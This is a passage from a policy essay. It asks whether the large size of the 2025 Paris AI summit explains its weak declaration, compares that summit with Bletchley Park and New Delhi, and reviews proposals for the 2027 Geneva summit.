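A more serious problem is that these calculations assume everyone has to agree, but no government in Paris had a formal veto. A state that disliked the declaration could decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did, and the others could still sign.

Under that rule, having more governments does no harm by itself. If each government considers ten clauses and has a 0.98 chance of accepting each one, about 82% will accept the whole text, whatever the size of the meeting. That is 82 signatories out of 100 governments, or about 24 out of 29.

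Size can still weaken a text if the host wants nearly everyone to sign. The host will then treat each reluctant government as if it had a veto, and the more governments it invites, the more clauses it will have to soften. France wanted this to some degree, since Agence Europe reported before the summit that the declaration should ideally have the support of as many participating countries as possible. Newcomers may also have more varied interests than the original 29 parties, so any one clause would be less likely to suit them all.

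But France kept the language on inclusiveness, the environment and multilateral cooperation, although this was probably part of why the United States did not sign. Perhaps it calculated that removing those passages would lose more governments than it gained. There is no public record of France dropping a specific promise because a hundred governments had to accept it.

Smaller groups did not always do better. The contact group on global governance had only 29 states and seven months to work, but its talks on making countries' standards compatible were inconclusive. The most specific agreements of the summit series came from small groups, such as the Bletchley Park statement on testing, which involved ten countries, the EU and nine companies. But the British had chosen governments that already cooperated on security, so their similar views may have mattered more than their small number.

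### Other explanations for a thin text

France may instead have simply wanted to talk about other things, in which case the declaration would have neglected frontier AI even with only thirty countries in Paris. The missing thresholds for severe risk fit this explanation well. The work on them was due at the summit, but France had not named it among the main results it was planning in November 2024. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo on how to organise the summits, Velasco, Trager and colleagues observed that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities.

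They also warned before the Paris meeting that a wider agenda could draw the series into broader disputes, such as those about regulating social media. This is more or less what happened when Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act in his plenary speech.

The choice of agenda explains less well why the declaration is so vague on France's own themes. A host that cared about work and the environment might have sought a date or a target for them, yet the text provides for observatories without a timetable. Covering six priorities in about two pages left little room for detail, but there was enough room for a date.

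Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the change of subject that others regretted. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, they supported the move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They were disappointed instead that the leading democracies had failed to find a common approach to regulation.

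#### The new American administration

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. If the change of president was decisive, the United States would have refused this text at a meeting of any size, and a close ally might have followed. The previous administration had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which fits this explanation. The reasons Tasioulas and colleagues gave for the American and British refusals also don't depend on how many countries attended. They linked the American refusal to Vance's dislike of "excessive regulation" and to the administration's "America First" policy. They thought Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington and already preferred a less cautious approach to regulation than the EU's.

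However, the new administration can explain who signed the declaration much better than why it contained so few commitments, because it took office too late to influence most of the content. France had described its main planned results in November, and EU officials were already discussing a draft on 14 January.

Britain also complained that the text included too little about national security, and the summit's size is a slightly more plausible explanation for that. A group of close allies could probably have written something about hostile states that use AI for cyberattacks, whereas China might have refused to sign a text with such a passage. But China also attended the Bletchley Park summit, where the British avoided this problem by discussing model testing in a separate session. France could have done the same within a large summit.

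#### A finished draft and a contest for money

If officials finish a text before a summit, the meeting will change little in it, whether 30 countries attend or 100. The main text of the Paris declaration hardly changed after 30 January, so the crowds at the national library or Station F cannot have made the declaration shallower. But governments also settled their texts before the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, so settling a text in advance cannot explain why one summit produced a weaker text than another.

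Competition for investment is a more promising explanation. Governments courting investors have reason to announce exact sums and to avoid rules that might put investors off. In Paris, Macron announced €109 billion and von der Leyen €200 billion, while the declaration included no funding. The companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul used the stage to show products instead.

The effect of France's pursuit of investment is hard to separate from the effect of the summit's size, because France invited so many companies partly to attract their money. That motive could have produced both a large summit and a declaration that required little of anyone, without either causing the other. But it does not explain why the United States refused to sign, since Vance and Macron both wanted lighter regulation and more money for AI.

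### What a larger meeting made possible

Small meetings leave out most of the world. Of the 58 states that signed the Paris declaration, 36 are not on Velasco and colleagues' list of original parties to the Bletchley Declaration. Participation widened less than this figure suggests, since 21 of the 36 belong to the EU, which took part at Bletchley Park, and New Zealand also attended.

That leaves 14 countries: Armenia, Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The number of African signatories rose from three to seven. Six of the Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

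Being in Paris had some value for a country that buys its AI systems from abroad, even if its officials changed nothing in the declaration. They could meet suppliers, find partners and hear what other governments were planning. But signing a nearly finished declaration is a weak form of participation, and the newcomers would have gained more from joining the contact groups.

#### Current AI

A large summit also lets some governments go ahead with a project while the rest stay out. For example, France launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, with the governments of Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Other backers included philanthropic organisations, such as the Omidyar Group and the McGovern Foundation, and the software company Salesforce. The partnership was to support high-quality datasets and open-source tools and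 infrastructure as public goods.

Ten governments form only 45 pairs, and in the earlier illustration the chance that all ten accept a clause is 0.82. More importantly, governments with doubts could stay out without blocking the others. Italy, for example, signed the declaration without committing to the related platform for public interest AI.

The partners began with $400 million, less than a sixth of the €2.5 billion budget mentioned in the French parliament. Even so, that sum was far more definite than anything in the declaration.

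The large format mattered less to this agreement than it may seem. Of the ten governments, only Morocco had no part in the Bletchley Declaration, either directly or through the EU. The other nine could have met at a much smaller summit, and the testing statement shows that a small summit can also produce an agreement among a few of its participants. Paris did give Current AI a deadline and a large audience, including companies and foundations that might fund it.

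### New Delhi as a test

India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was much larger than the Paris summit, so it is a useful test of the claim that size prevents agreement. The organisers planned it for 16 to 20 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre and added a day because so many people wanted to see the exhibition, which had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. The research symposium was on 18 February and the leaders' plenary on 19 February, with a round table for chief executives that evening.

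More than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers attended. Company guests included Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants and notes that this was the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only.

The government kept this crowd away from the leaders by closing the venue to the public on 19 February, which annoyed people who had registered for that day. Alanoca and Okolo also reported that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, complained that civil society groups were left out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the large technology companies attended. She spoke on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

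#### Who endorsed the declaration

The reported counts of signatories differ but are consistent. On 21 February, India's IT minister gave the count as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists both and reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit.

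All the G7 countries endorsed the 2026 declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused the Paris declaration, therefore endorsed one from a larger event a year later.

| Summit | People | Countries taking part | Countries endorsing | United States and Britain |
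|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 | 28 | 28 | Both endorsed |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 at the summit proper | Over 100 | 58 | Neither signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 recorded, including the exhibition | About 118 | 89 | Both endorsed |

About 75% of the countries participating in the larger New Delhi summit endorsed its declaration, against at most 58% in Paris. Three summits are too few for a statistical test, but this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that size was the main obstacle to consensus.

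The New Delhi declaration fits better with the idea that a host can win signatures by asking for less. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* described the text as voluntary principles under seven headings, including wider access to AI, trust, and AI for science. The Paris declaration did not demand much either, but the US government reportedly disliked its language on inclusiveness and the environment.

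Better relations with India may also have helped bring in the United States. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of computer chips, whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Nolan saw this as a significant improvement in relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. The United States had a reason to be friendly to the Indian hosts that it apparently did not have in Paris.

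Pax Silica is another example of a smaller group doing something more definite than the summit as a whole. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which Indian and foreign AI companies made two voluntary promises, are a weaker example.

CSIS was therefore probably right that more governments make a detailed common text harder to write, but there is little sign that this decided the outcome in Paris. France's choice of subjects better explains the missing thresholds, and American politics better explains the missing signatures. The number of governments may have made the rest of the text vaguer, but measuring how much would require the comments that ministries sent to Paris before 30 January.

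### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland has planned only two days for the next summit, in June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its priorities are using AI for prosperity and using it safely and responsibly. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit and bring in leading figures from Switzerland and abroad.

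The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Council promises that sponsors' money will not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes. This is a sensible rule for a summit that expects companies to attend, although a company can influence an agenda without being a sponsor.

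The Swiss want partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches" that outlast the summit. Governments could achieve that through several agreements among different groups, without a declaration that everyone has to accept.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the "Road to Geneva", a series of events before the Geneva summit, will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. But one early meeting, a round table in Zurich on 1 April 2026 that two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate, was by invitation only. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* describes it as a source of ideas for Switzerland's summit strategy. It took place more than fourteen months before the summit, early enough for the participants' suggestions to make a difference.

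An event listing from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, places the Geneva summit alongside both AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's large annual gathering, and a symposium on participatory AI. The Swiss can therefore leave most of the exhibitions and public talks to other organisers and keep their own two days for governments and a limited number of guests.

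Alanoca and Okolo were wary of relying on AI for Good, because almost half of its speakers the previous year had come from technology companies. They also pointed out that visas and Geneva's high prices could keep people away, and asked the organisers to support the people who most need help attending. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

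### Proposals to separate the fair from the negotiation

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had proposed a formal split into two tracks. On Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate about advanced AI, with the leading companies present, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and deal with AI in the public interest. They advised governments to concentrate any political declaration on Track 1.

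Their provisional list for the core group has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. In the earlier illustration, 16 parties make 120 pairs, and the probability that all 16 parties accept a clause is 0.72.

The core group would also set its own agenda, while each host would choose the subjects of Track 2. The previous, current and next hosts would develop a multi-year plan together, with a small permanent team and technical meetings between summits. These arrangements might deepen negotiation more than the smaller guest list would. If they had existed in 2025, officials would have been responsible for continuing the work on thresholds when the summit passed from Seoul to Paris, even if the French government had little interest in the subject.

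A small core group would still contain the hardest disagreements. The list of 16 includes China and the two governments best known for refusing the Paris declaration, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Since the core group would choose the hosts and form the committee that runs the summits, the countries on Track 2 would have little control over the series. According to the memo, a select group would lose some legitimacy, but getting decisions that governments can act on would justify the loss.

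In *One Year Later*, a July 2026 update, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues again argued for two tracks. They found that after Paris and New Delhi, the summit series had grown but still depended on informal arrangements and on agendas set by each host. They wanted to keep the public events without letting them displace sustained work on frontier AI.

Some European officials told CSIS after the Paris summit that they were considering asking for no more summits. They preferred to work through the Global Partnership on AI and the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel.

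Something like a division between small and large meetings has since developed outside the series. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France in the summer of 2026, and the UN held the first session of its dialogue for all 193 member states in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the dialogue and more than 3,000 people took part. The dialogue led to a summary by the co-chairs, so the governments did not have to agree on wording, but the summary does not commit them to anything.

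Campaigners may not welcome a stricter separation. Alanoca and Okolo asked for civil society groups to help design the agenda in Geneva and take part in the main discussions, because they thought these groups had already been sidelined in New Delhi. A two-track summit could sideline them more permanently, unless the core group gave them seats or at least published its drafts early enough for them to comment.
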